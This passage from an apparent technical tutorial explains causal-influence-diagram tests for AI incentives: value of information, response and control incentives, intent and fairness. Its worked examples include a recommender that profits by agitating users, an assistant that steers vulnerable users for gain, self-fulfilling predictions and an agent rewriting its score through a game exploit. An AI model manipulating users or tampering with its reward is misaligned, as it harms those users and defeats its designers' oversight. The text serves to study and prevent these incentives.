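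For example, suppose there are two racial groups of equal size, and 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B attend the better of two schools. Students from the better school average 70 marks at university, and students from the other average 60. If the university penalises the squared error of each prediction, the best system predicts 70 or 60 depending on the student's school. Suppose also that anyone who would attend the better school as a member of group B would attend it as a member of group A. Race then determines the school for 40 percent of students, and changing their race would change their predicted marks by 10.

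As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding each applicant's high school from the system. Its best option is then to predict 66 for everyone, so the response incentive on race disappears, but the average squared error rises by 24. Hiding the school also gives race a positive value of information. If the system learned each applicant's race, it would predict 68 for group A and 64 for group B, which would remove 4 of the added 24.

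The university therefore has to watch what other inputs it supplies. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system may gain access to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations. For example, an applicant's postcode might reveal something about race. The system would then have a reason to use the postcode, and its predictions could respond to race again. A positive value of information for race gives designers early warning of this problem.

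### The link to counterfactual fairness

In the grade example, the response incentive on race also bears on whether the predictions are fair. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a standard for this in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been just as likely had their race, gender or other sensitive attribute been different. In symbols, a policy is fair with respect to an attribute A if

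P(D_a′ = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every set of observations o, and every pair of attribute values a and a′ where people with attribute a and observations o exist. To work out the left-hand side, one first uses what is known about the person to infer the background variables. One then changes the attribute and lets the effects flow through the model, which may alter the observations themselves. In the grade example, changing an applicant's race may change which school they went to.

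Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on that attribute. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy is fair because its decision in each case would be the same if the attribute were different.

The other direction takes more work because fairness concerns probabilities, while the definition of a response concerns individual cases. Suppose two options are equally good for everyone and a system chooses between them by tossing a coin. For men it chooses the first option on heads, and for women on tails. Each option is equally likely for both sexes, so the policy is fair, but changing a person's sex would reverse the decision. The proof replaces any random policy with one that always takes, say, the first of the options the original policy might have chosen. The new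 policy is still optimal, since an optimal policy chooses at random only between equally good options. Because the original policy was fair, changing the attribute doesn't change which options it might have chosen, so the new policy makes the same choice.

Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if that attribute is causally upstream of the decision. In the grade example, both race and gender are therefore possible sources of unfairness. Testing for a response incentive narrows this to race, because a predictor can be as accurate as possible without using gender. Where there is a response incentive, training for accuracy alone cannot produce a system that is both optimal and fair. The designers have to change the inputs or the objective, or accept a less accurate system.

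Withholding the sensitive attribute is sometimes the wrong change, because it can create a response incentive on that attribute. Suppose an entrance test marks group B down by 5 points relative to ability, and that grades depend only on ability. A system that sees both the score and the applicant's group can add the 5 points back, so its predictions do not respond to group. If the designers withhold the applicant's group, even the best system cannot correct each score and has to rely on the biased scores, so its predictions do respond to group.

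### When the influence runs through a legitimate variable

Some researchers think counterfactual fairness condemns too much. Carey and colleagues describe a system that estimates a driver's accident risk from marital status and home address. In their invented diagram, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents the authorities record. Marital status does not affect recorded accidents, and age affects them but has no path to the estimate. Of race, marital status and age, only race therefore has a response incentive. Someone might reply that the system does nothing wrong by using address, since it is a reasonable basis for estimating risk.

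Kilbertus and colleagues made this criticism in 2017. They call a variable such as the address "resolving" if one accepts that the attribute may influence decisions through it. According to the 2026 review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, their work refined counterfactual fairness by separating legitimate paths from the rest.

Kusner and colleagues consider a similar case, in which women are less likely to win a university place only because they apply for more competitive courses. One may judge that the choice of course is not unfair, so a supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* includes a version of the definition that applies only to selected paths. Chiappa developed this idea in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), drawing on the Berkeley admissions figures. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also describes the influence of gender through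 choice of department in that case as "not unfair".

The path-specific definition changes the attribute along some paths and leaves it alone along others. For a system that sees both an applicant's race and their school, ordinary counterfactual fairness compares the actual prediction with

D(a′, S(a′)),

where a′ is the changed race and S(a′) is the school that the applicant would then have attended. If the path through the school is legitimate, the comparison is instead with D(a′, S(a)), which changes the race that the system sees but keeps the applicant's actual school. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the general form for several intermediate variables. If one counts every path as unfair, the path-specific definition can reduce to the ordinary one, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out.

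In the grade example, race affects the prediction only through the high school, so whether the system is fair depends entirely on whether that path is legitimate. If it is, the original system is fair and the university has no reason to give up accuracy by removing the school as an input. In proposing their remedy, Everitt and colleagues assume that the path is not legitimate.

*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) offers one of several rules for deciding whether a path is justified. It separates proxy variables from explaining variables, which have a genuine bearing on the decision. In its hiring example, a candidate's political views may affect how much community service they do, but the service record is also good evidence of suitability for the job. A path is justified if at least one of its intermediate variables is an explaining variable. This rule is lenient,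 since a single relevant qualification at the end of a path would excuse whatever happened earlier on it.

A simpler convention treats only the direct path from the attribute to the decision as unfair. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) describes this as typical in applications. *SPARC* (2024) also adopts it, arguing that ruling out all influence can be "overly restrictive" when the attribute legitimately affects the predicted outcome. Under this convention, a system that does not take race as an input cannot be unfair with respect to race. That seems too lenient if the intermediate variable is a product of discrimination, as school attendance may be.

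*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) observes that path-specific fairness leaves institutions to decide which paths are admissible. An institution that benefits from using a variable has a motive to call that variable's path legitimate. The graph can show that a path exists, but whether the path is acceptable has to be judged on other grounds.

Carey and colleagues suggest a test that does not require labeling paths. Under this test, there is an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and positive value of information. The reasoning is that a system with nothing to gain by learning someone's race is not using its other inputs to infer it. In the accident example, age has value of information but no response incentive, race has a response incentive but no value of information, and marital status has neither. None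 has both, so the test finds no incentive for unfairness.

This result is hard to accept for race. In the diagram, address affects how many accidents the authorities record, but not how many happen. Drivers in some areas would therefore get higher risk estimates without being more dangerous, and race affects who lives in those areas. The combined test can show that the system is not using address as a substitute for race, but it does not detect bias in the records the system learns to predict.

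Carey and colleagues left a path-specific version of the response incentive to later work. Ashurst and colleagues gave a graphical criterion for path-specific effects in 2022. Everitt and colleagues note that the general approach works for any definition of fairness, because one can always ask whether every optimal policy violates it.

### What the test leaves open

The test gives a yes-or-no answer. A policy counts as responding whether its decision changes for one user in a million or for every user. Measuring how much a decision depends on an attribute requires the model's numerical values. The anti-money laundering paper proposes a counterfactual flip rate, which is how often a classifier's output changes when one sets the attribute to a chosen reference value. In the news example, making the news bad on a quiet day would change the posts for 60 percent of users.

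The test also does not show whether the response is appropriate. A recommender that observes mood shows provocative posts to agitated users, but a developer might prefer it to show them neutral posts. There would be a response incentive on mood under either objective, as long as the best posts depended on mood. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about commands. People want AI systems to respond correctly to an instruction to switch off, but the graphical test cannot distinguish between responses.

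Response incentives also depend on the direction of the arrows. Suppose agitated users seek out bad news, rather than bad news agitating users. The records might show the same correlation between news and mood. But changing what a user reads would no longer change the mood that the recommender observes, so there would be no response incentive on the news. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in which two diagrams fit the same data under every policy but differ on response incentives. Choosing between them requires an experiment or other knowledge of what causes what.

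This knowledge is often hard to get. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review of 414 articles by Alves and colleagues, who found no study that had implemented counterfactual fairness on real credit data. They attribute this to the difficulty of specifying a causal graph. The graphical test for response incentives requires less information than a full calculation of counterfactual fairness, since it needs only the graph's arrows, but it still needs all of them.

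The absence of a response incentive means only that some optimal policy ignores the variable. Training may produce a different optimal policy, as in the example where calm users click equally on both kinds of posts. It may also produce a slightly suboptimal one. Suppose the university trains its grade predictor on 50 men and 50 women whose marks have a standard deviation of 10. Even if gender has no effect on grades, the two groups' average marks could easily differ by 2 points by chance. A system that fits these averages will predict different grades for men and women.

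Designers can prevent this error by removing gender from the inputs. Because the link from gender is nonrequisite, removing it does not lower the best accuracy the system can achieve. In this diagram gender has no other path to the prediction, so a system without that input cannot respond to gender, whatever policy it learns.

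## Testing for control incentives: does the agent gain by changing the state?

In the base case the recommender observes nothing, so it has no response incentive on any variable. Its provocative posts still agitate the 36 percent of users who start calm and are susceptible. To find out whether it gains clicks by agitating them, we have to follow the arrows that leave the decision.

### Value of control

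Value of control is the counterpart of value of information. One again solves the decision problem twice, but in one version the agent can set the variable as it likes:

value of control = best expected utility when the agent also sets the variable − best expected utility when it does not.

In decision analysis, the value of control is the most a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable, a definition Everitt and colleagues (2019) quote from Shachter and Heckerman.

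Suppose a wizard offers to set the later mood, H1. The recommender would make every user agitated and show everyone provocative posts. It would earn 6 clicks per user, 1.2 more than the 4.8 it earns without the wizard. If the wizard offered to set the earlier mood, H0, instead, the recommender would make the same choice and gain the same amount. Making every user susceptible to provocation would also be worth 1.2 clicks per user.

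These three values are equal, but the recommender's posts can change only the later mood, so value of control overstates what the recommender will try to do. The same is true in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 recommender diagram, which admits value of control for the user's original opinions and for the system's model of those opinions, although the posts influence neither.

### Control that only improves information

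The wizard can also change how a variable depends on its causes, which matters when the agent uses that variable as evidence. The recommender that sees only typing speed, which identifies the mood correctly for 80 percent of users, gets 4.96 clicks. If the wizard made typing speed a perfect guide to mood, the recommender would get 5.4, so control over typing speed is worth 0.44 clicks. All of this gain comes from better information, since typing speed affects clicks only through the choice of posts. A weaker wizard, who could only make everyone type in the same way, would remove the signal and reduce clicks to 4.8.

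Controlling the step count in the 2019 calorie example is valuable for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues call this an indirect incentive because the step count affects fitness through the system's own decision, whereas the incentive on physical activity is direct.

The fitness tracker example also shows that a variable can be useful to control but not to know, or useful to know but not to control. A system that already knows which firmware the tracker runs gains nothing by learning about the tracker's designer, but a more skilled designer would have produced a better tracker. Dirty gym clothes may reveal exercise that the step count missed, but dirtying someone's clothes without exercise would not improve their fitness.

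The test for value of control is to delete the nonrequisite information links from the diagram and look for a directed path from the variable to utility, which may pass through the decision. The base case has such a path, H0 → H1 → U, so the diagram admits value of control for both moods. In the Mr Jones example, the only path from the newspaper to the grass runs through a nonrequisite link, so controlling the newspaper has no value.

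As in the test for response incentives, some optimal policy ignores the nonrequisite observations, so if no path remains, changing the variable X cannot change this policy's score. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues build a model for each kind of path. If the path avoids the decision, they set X to 0 and let each later node copy the one before it, so the agent gains 1 by setting X to 1. If the path runs through the decision, they reuse the hidden coin from the proof for response incentives, but with X normally at 0, which prevents the agent from seeing the coin. Setting X to 1 lets the agent see it and raises the expected score from 0 to 1.

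A positive value can be a useful warning even for a variable the agent seems unable to influence, because the diagram may be incomplete. The 2019 paper cites a demonstration that the right sequence of moves makes a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own score. A diagram of the game as its designers understood it would still show that the scoring mechanism is worth controlling, even though it would have no arrow from the moves to that mechanism.

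### The control incentive

To predict what an agent will use its decision to influence, we need to know whether the decision can change a variable and whether that change would affect the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues combine these questions in a nested counterfactual, which keeps the agent's actual decision but gives the variable the value it would have had under another decision.

Let X_d be the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d. Let U(X_d) be the utility the agent would get if X took that value and the agent's actual decision otherwise had its usual effects. Given observations o, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

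E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some alternative decision d.

In the base case the recommender always shows provocative posts. Keep those posts, but put each user in the mood that neutral posts would have produced, so that 60 percent are calm and 40 percent agitated. The recommender would earn

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.0 clicks.

It actually earns 4.8, so 1.8 clicks per user depend on how the posts affect the user's mood. Since no other policy is optimal, there is a control incentive on H1. The extra clicks all come from the 36 percent of users whom the posts agitate, who each click 6 times instead of once.

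The following table combines each kind of post with each set of moods.

| Posts shown | Moods that neutral posts produce | Moods that provocative posts produce |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.8 clicks | 2.72 clicks |
| Provocative | 3.0 clicks | 4.8 clicks |

If posts could not affect moods, provocative posts would earn 0.8 fewer clicks than neutral ones instead of 1 more, so the recommender would do better with neutral posts.

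The same calculation for H0, the user's earlier mood, gives a difference of zero. That mood would have been the same whichever posts the recommender showed, so there is no control incentive on it, even though its value of control is 1.2.

In their Alignment Forum introduction, Everitt and colleagues explain the definition by imagining two copies of the decision. The first affects the world only through the variable, and the second has all the remaining effects. For the recommender, the first copy determines the user's mood and the second determines which posts the user can click on. With the second copy fixed at provocative posts, changing the first to neutral posts reduces clicks from 4.8 to 3.0. Value of control instead measures what the agent would gain from complete control over the mood, including changes that no available post can produce.

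The recommender in this example never observes anyone's mood. A developer who withheld all data about users' feelings would prevent it from responding to moods, but would leave the control incentive in place.

### Finding a control incentive in a diagram

A graph admits a control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to utility. The path D → H1 → U meets this condition. H0 fails because no directed path leads to it from the decision. Utility itself qualifies whenever the decision affects it, as expected, since the agent tries to raise utility. The test doesn't require deleting information links first, because nothing downstream of the decision can point back to it.

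The rule is sound because the agent cannot gain by changing X unless a path runs from the decision through X to utility. If the decision cannot affect X, X would have had the same value under any other decision. If X cannot affect utility, changing its value makes no difference to the agent. The rule is also complete, because whenever such a path exists, some model with that graph has a control incentive. In one such model, the decision is 0 or 1 and every later node on the path, including utility, copies it. The agent then chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but would get 0 if X had the value that choosing 0 produces.

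In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to a question-answering system that scores points for correct answers. People act on the answers, so a causal path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the score. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The system has an incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions, even though its designers wanted it only to report what would happen.

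### Preserving a state

An agent can have a control incentive on a state that it leaves unchanged. Suppose the recommender observes the earlier mood and the user is calm. It shows neutral posts and earns 5 clicks. Now keep the neutral posts but give the user the mood that provocative posts would have produced, which is agitated with probability 0.6. The recommender would earn

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 clicks.

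The agent's earnings depend on the user's later mood, H1, and its choice of posts affects H1. The agent therefore has a control incentive on H1, even though the user ends up exactly as calm as before.

The recommender leaves calm users alone because provocative posts too often fail to agitate them. It has no preference for calm itself, since an agitated user who sees provocative posts gives 6 clicks. If provocative posts agitated more than 80 percent of calm users instead of 60 percent, they would get more clicks than neutral posts, and the recommender would start to provoke calm users. A developer who saw that moods were stable might miss how easily the recommender could start doing this.

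If the user is already agitated, the recommender has no control incentive on the later mood. Both kinds of post leave the user agitated, so the counterfactual mood is the same as the actual one. The definition depends on what the agent has observed, so the same recommender has a control incentive for some users and not for others.

### When the effect costs the agent utility

The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so it also covers effects that make the agent worse off. For example, suppose provocative posts get 6 clicks from calm users and 4 from agitated ones, while neutral posts get 3 and 1. Provocative posts now get more clicks whatever the user's mood. In the base case they average 4.48 clicks, against 2.2 for neutral posts, but they would average 5.2 if they didn't change users' moods.

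Agitating users now reduces the recommender's clicks by 0.72 per user, and it would avoid agitating them if it could get the same clicks another way. There is still a control incentive on H1, because the decision affects utility through the users' mood. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe control incentives as covering cases in which the agent would "benefit (or suffer)" from its influence. Testing whether an agent gains by changing a person therefore requires checking whether the change raises or lowers the agent's utility.

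### Intent: was the effect a reason for the choice?

An agent intends the effects it acts to bring about, but not those it merely accepts. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurance company were going to pay him anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

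Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They suppose that the effects of the agent's chosen action would occur whatever it did, and check whether some alternative action would then be at least as good. If so, those effects were enough to explain the choice. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would have been enough.

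The definition of intention applies to sets of variables because people can have several motives. In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people and values their deaths equally. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant it, so the definition correctly implies that he intended both deaths.

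For the recommender, the test is to give users the moods that provocative posts produce and check whether neutral posts would then earn as many clicks. Neutral posts would earn 2.72 clicks, compared with 4.8 for provocative posts, so the definition implies that the recommender does not intend to agitate users. Agitation is not enough to explain the choice of provocative posts, because agitated users click more only if they see those posts. (Fixing the number of clicks as well as mood would close the gap, but so would fixing clicks alone, so mood is not part of a minimal set.)

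The extended version of the 2021 incentives paper calls this a test for additive intent, because it adds the effect to an alternative. It also defines subtractive intent, which is present if the chosen policy does no better than the alternative once the effect is removed from the chosen policy. Without their effect on mood, provocative posts earn 3.0 clicks, less than the 3.8 from neutral posts, so the recommender has subtractive intent to agitate users, though it has no additive intent.

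The two tests agree in simpler cases. If an agitated user gave 6 clicks and a calm one gave 2, regardless of which posts they saw, then neutral posts combined with the moods from provocative posts would get as many clicks as provocative posts do, and the recommender would have intent in both senses. In the running example, the subtractive test seems closer to what people mean by manipulation, because the recommender would stop showing provocative posts if they no longer agitated anyone.

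Subtractive intent also resembles a control incentive more closely. Both start from the optimal policy and remove its effect through the variable. A control incentive requires only that utility change, while subtractive intent requires utility to fall at least to the level of the alternative. When provocative posts were better for everyone and agitation reduced the recommender's clicks, the recommender had a control incentive but neither kind of intent.

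### What intent depends on

Intent depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a recommender that believes users' moods are fixed cannot intend to change them. It can still have a control incentive on mood, because the test for that incentive uses a model of how users actually react.

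Intent also depends on the policy the agent chose, while a control incentive requires a condition to hold under every optimal policy. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender with two optimal policies for keeping a user watching. It can match their taste for comedy or drama, or show addictive content. Suppose we add a variable for whether the user is hooked, where only addictive content hooks people and hooked users watch anything. A recommender that matches tastes does equally well whether or not its users are hooked, so there is no control incentive on this variable. But a recommender that has learned the addictive policy relies on its users being hooked. Measured against a policy of showing comedies to everyone, it intends to hook them. A trained system may therefore manipulate people even when there is no control incentive.

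The alternative used for comparison can also change whether an agent counts as intending an effect. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both effects. If it is an equally well-paid job that would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Likewise, the recommender that observes moods has subtractive intent to keep calm users calm relative to a policy of showing everyone provocative posts. It has no such intent relative to showing everyone neutral posts, because calm users would stay calm under either policy.

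The choice of variables can also change whether an effect counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the person also intends the death. A modeller who combined a user's attention and agitation in one variable could create a similar problem.

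Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define which outcome of a variable the agent intends: the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to bring this outcome about. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition would make this the intended outcome, although the recommender does not cause it. In their own definition, Ward and colleagues fix outcomes only in the particular cases where doing so removes the agent's reason to act. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They also develop a version for testing trained systems from their behaviour.

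### Impact incentives and mere influence

An agent's decision can change people in ways that have no effect on its utility. Suppose agitated users quarrel with their families, and these quarrels do not affect clicks. In the base case the recommender agitates 36 percent of its users, which causes quarrels. It gains nothing from the quarrels, so it has no control incentive on them and no intent to cause them.

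An impact incentive covers side effects of this kind. To test for one, a developer chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy, in at least one case, moves it further from its baseline value than the threshold. The table below uses neutral posts as the baseline and counts any change.

| What the recommender observes | Variable | Can posts change it? | Control incentive | Impact incentive |
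|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Earlier mood | No | No | No |
| Nothing | Later mood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | Family quarrels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earlier mood | Later mood | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier mood | Family quarrels | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows mere influence. The recommender could cause quarrels by provoking calm users, but its best policy does not. The row above it is the preservation case, in which the recommender's clicks depend on the later mood but its best policy leaves every user in the same mood as neutral posts would. If the baseline were provocative posts, both rows would show an impact incentive, because 36 percent of users would be calmer under the best policy than under the baseline.

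A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable if the decision affects both the variable and utility, even along separate paths. If the decision cannot affect the variable, no policy can move it from its baseline value. If the decision cannot affect utility, every policy is optimal, so the agent has no reason to depart from the baseline policy. If both paths exist, we can build a model in which the variable and utility each copy the decision, so the agent has to change the variable to earn the higher utility.

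This rule is wider than the one for control incentives because it does not require the variable to affect utility. Intent has the same graphical rule as a control incentive. Both tests set the variable to the value it would have had under another policy and check what happens to utility, so both need a path from the decision through the variable to utility. Without that path, the variable cannot help explain why one policy does better than another. The model in which every node copies the decision has additive intent, subtractive intent and a control incentive, so the same construction proves completeness for all three.

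The difference between a control incentive and a side effect affects the choice of remedy. Path-specific objectives remove control incentives but may leave side effects, while impact measures penalise departures from a baseline whether or not the agent benefits from them.

### Where the utility is drawn

The same machine can have a control incentive in one diagram and none in another. Many learning systems choose actions by estimating the reward each will bring. If a developer draws the reward as the agent's utility, a path runs from the action through the future state to the reward, and the graph admits a control incentive on that state. If the developer draws the estimate as the utility, no such path exists, because the system computes the estimate from the present state and the action before the future state exists. The diagram then shows changes to the future state as side effects, even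 though the machine's behavior is the same.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem in actor-critic systems, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's only objective is to get good scores from the critic, so the single-agent test finds no control incentive on the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

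A recommender that ranks posts by predicted clicks can have the same problem. If its predictions come from past users, it will learn that provocative posts earn 4.8 clicks and neutral posts 3.8. These numbers include the effect of agitation, even though the recommender has no variable for mood. For a system trained this way, it seems safer to draw the users' actual clicks as the utility, since the predictions reflect whatever the posts did to the users who supplied the data.

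## Reading the tests together: input, target, both or neither

Value of information, response incentives, value of control and control incentives fit into a two-by-two table. The rows separate information from control, and the columns separate what an agent would want if it were available from what the agent can act on now.

| | What the agent would want if it could | What the agent can act on now |
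|---|---|---|
| Information | Value of information: would it gain by observing the variable? | Response incentive: must its decision track the variable? |
| Control | Value of control: would it gain by setting the variable? | Control incentive: does its decision affect its utility through the variable? |

The left-hand column includes things the agent cannot influence. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it may have no way to make that happen.

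Entries on the right are only sometimes narrower versions of their neighbours on the left. In the earlier example, there was a response incentive on the news, although the news had no value of information. In the control row, every graph that admits a control incentive on a variable also admits value of control for it, because a path from the decision through the variable to utility includes a path from the variable to utility. With actual numbers, however, a control incentive can exist without value of control. If provocative posts agitated every calm user, the recommender would earn 6 clicks from everyone. It would already have full control of the later mood, so being able to set that mood directly would add no clicks. Value of control would therefore be zero, even though 3 of the 6 clicks would depend on what the posts did to the user's mood.

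Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply all four questions to a small example in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. An agent observes the current state of its surroundings and acts, and its reward depends on the next state. The current state has value of information, value of control and a response incentive, but no control incentive, because the action comes too late to affect it. The next state has value of control and a control incentive, but the agent cannot observe it in time to respond. The agent therefore treats the current state only as an input and the next state only as a target.

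### Why one node cannot be both

The graphical tests imply the same split in every diagram with one decision, so no variable X in such a diagram can have both a response incentive and a control incentive.

1. If there is a response incentive on X, a path of arrows leads from X to the decision.
2. If there is a control incentive on X, a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to utility.
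3. Together, these paths lead from X to the decision and back to X. That is a loop, and Everitt and colleagues define causal influence diagrams as graphs without loops.

This argument depends only on the two tests being sound, so it holds whatever the numbers are. A node with a control incentive also cannot have value of information, because that test applies only to variables the decision does not affect. Value of control can occur together with any of the others.

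A lasting human state can still be both an input and a target, because it has more than one node. It can be tested for each incentive by checking whether any of its nodes lies on a path of the required kind. When the recommender observes the earlier mood, H0, the set containing H0 and H1 has both incentives, because the posts depend on H0 and affect clicks through H1. The table gives the results for each node separately.

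| What the recommender observes | Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Control incentive | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Earlier mood | 0.6 clicks | No | 1.2 clicks | No | Neither |
| Nothing | Later mood | Cannot apply | No | 1.2 clicks | Yes | Target |
| Earlier mood | Earlier mood | 0.6 clicks | Yes | 0.6 clicks | No | Input |
| Earlier mood | Later mood | Cannot apply | No | 0.6 clicks | Yes | Target |
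| Either | Family quarrels | Cannot apply | No | 0 clicks | No | Neither |

In the base case, the user's mood is only a target. Once the recommender can observe the user's mood, a calm user's mood is both an input and a target. The mood of a user who arrives agitated is only an input, because no post can change it.

The two rows are marked "neither" for different reasons. The recommender would gain by knowing or setting the earlier mood but can't do either, and adding one information link would turn that mood into an input. It can cause quarrels but gains nothing from them. This second kind of "neither" protects users less than it may seem to. Carey and colleagues warn that having no incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. Suppose users quarrel with their families when they stay up late on the app, and the recommender earns more the later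 they stay. It has a control incentive on their bedtime and none on the quarrels, but it may choose the same posts as a recommender that profited from quarrels.

The reading also depends on what the modeller counts as the decision. An assistant sends many messages in one conversation, and *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes two ways to apply the single-decision tests. One can examine a single message while holding the rules for the others fixed, or treat the assistant's whole strategy as one decision. With the first method, the user's mood halfway through can be a target of one message and an input to the next. With the second, that mood comes after the decision and so can only be a target, even if the assistant adjusts every message to the user's mood.

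### When control replaces information

An agent that can change a state may have less reason to find out what it is. In the running example, provocative posts agitate a calm user with probability 0.6. Suppose the probability is 0.9 instead. Calm users then give provocative posts

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 clicks,

which is more than the 5 they give neutral posts. Agitated users still give provocative posts 6 clicks and neutral ones 2. The recommender should now provoke everyone, for an average of 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.7 clicks. Learning a user's mood would never change its choice, so the value of information for H0 falls from 0.6 to 0. The response incentive on H0 disappears too, even if the recommender observes it.

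The control incentive grows from 1.8 to 2.7 clicks per user. If the recommender showed the same provocative posts but users kept the moods that neutral posts would have left them in, it would earn 3.0 clicks per user, as before, instead of 5.7.

The table repeats the calculation for several probabilities. The last column is for a recommender that does not observe the earlier mood.

| Chance of agitating a calm user | Value of information for earlier mood | Response incentive if the recommender observes it | Clicks that depend on changing moods |
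|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | No | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | No | 2.7 |

In the first three rows, the value of information and the control difference add up to 2.4 clicks. If q is the chance of agitating a calm user, the value of information is 2.4 − 3q and the control difference is 3q, for any q between about 0.27 and 0.8. The total is constant because a recommender that knows each user's mood earns 5.4 clicks, while showing provocative posts to everyone would earn 3.0 if the posts could not change moods. The uninformed recommender makes up part of this gap by agitating calm users, and the value of information is the rest.

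In the last row, the recommender shows every user the same posts, and 94 percent of users end up agitated, compared with 40 percent when the probability is 0.6 and the recommender observes moods. Someone who checked only whether the recommender used data on moods would miss this problem.

### When information makes control pay

Information and control can also reinforce each other. Suppose an assistant can either give a user a plain answer, which yields a utility of 1, or try to steer the user towards something the assistant profits from. Steering changes the state of mind of the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable to it and yields 10 with each of them. It has no effect on the other users' state of mind and yields −5 with each of them, perhaps because they complain.

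An assistant that cannot tell users apart should give everyone a plain answer, since steering everyone would yield 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.7 on average. An assistant that observes vulnerability can steer the vulnerable users and answer the rest plainly, which yields

0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18.

Observing vulnerability is therefore worth 0.18 per user. All of this value comes from steering, because the assistant gains 9 from each vulnerable user it steers and treats everyone else as before. If steering could not change anyone, it would always yield −5, so the assistant would never steer and observing vulnerability would be worth nothing.

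Control incentives can also depend on what the assistant observes. The uninformed assistant has no control incentive on the user's later state of mind, because a plain answer yields 1 whatever that state is. The informed assistant has one when the user is vulnerable. If it steered such a user but the user's state of mind stayed as a plain answer would have left it, the assistant would get −5 instead of 10. The added observation creates this incentive even though the assistant has the same power to change people in both versions.

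An imperfect observation can be enough, because the assistant gains from steering once it is more than 40 percent sure that a user is vulnerable. If a signal flags 90 percent of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, only 27 percent of the users it flags are vulnerable, so the assistant does best to ignore it. If the signal wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others, 65 percent of flagged users are vulnerable. The assistant then does best to steer everyone the signal flags, and the signal is worth about 0.10 per user. A developer who improves a user profile for unrelated reasons could push the assistant past the 40 percent threshold.

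Such steering would be easy to miss. If a tester tried the informed assistant on 100 randomly chosen users, there is a 13 percent chance that none of them would be vulnerable, even though the vulnerable 2 percent of users account for 17 percent of the assistant's utility.

The recommender and this assistant have the same diagram: an earlier state, a decision, a later state that depends on both, and a utility that depends on the decision and the later state. So we can't tell from the arrows whether information and control will replace or reinforce each other. This matters for privacy rules because hiding vulnerability from the assistant stops the steering, but the original recommender, when it can't observe mood, provokes calm users it would otherwise have left alone.

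### An assistant and its user

The same method applies to an AI assistant helping a user with a task. The relevant human states are the user's skill at the task, their mood, their reliance on the assistant for work they could do themselves, and the instruction they give. The assistant can at least partly infer the earlier version of each state from the conversation, and its reply may affect the later version.

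Developers could base the assistant's reward either on whether the user solves the task that day or on whether the user renews their subscription at the end of the month. The table is based on the assumptions that the user has to carry out the last steps of the task, that the instruction doesn't change during the task, and that any change in reliance shows only in later tasks.

| Human state | Reward for a solved task | Reward for a continued subscription |
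|---|---|---|
| Skill | Both: a beginner needs simpler steps, and learning them helps the user finish | Both: the best reply depends on skill, and a user who can manage alone may cancel |
| Mood | Both: a frustrated user needs a shorter answer and may otherwise give up | Both: the best reply depends on mood, and contented users are more likely to renew |
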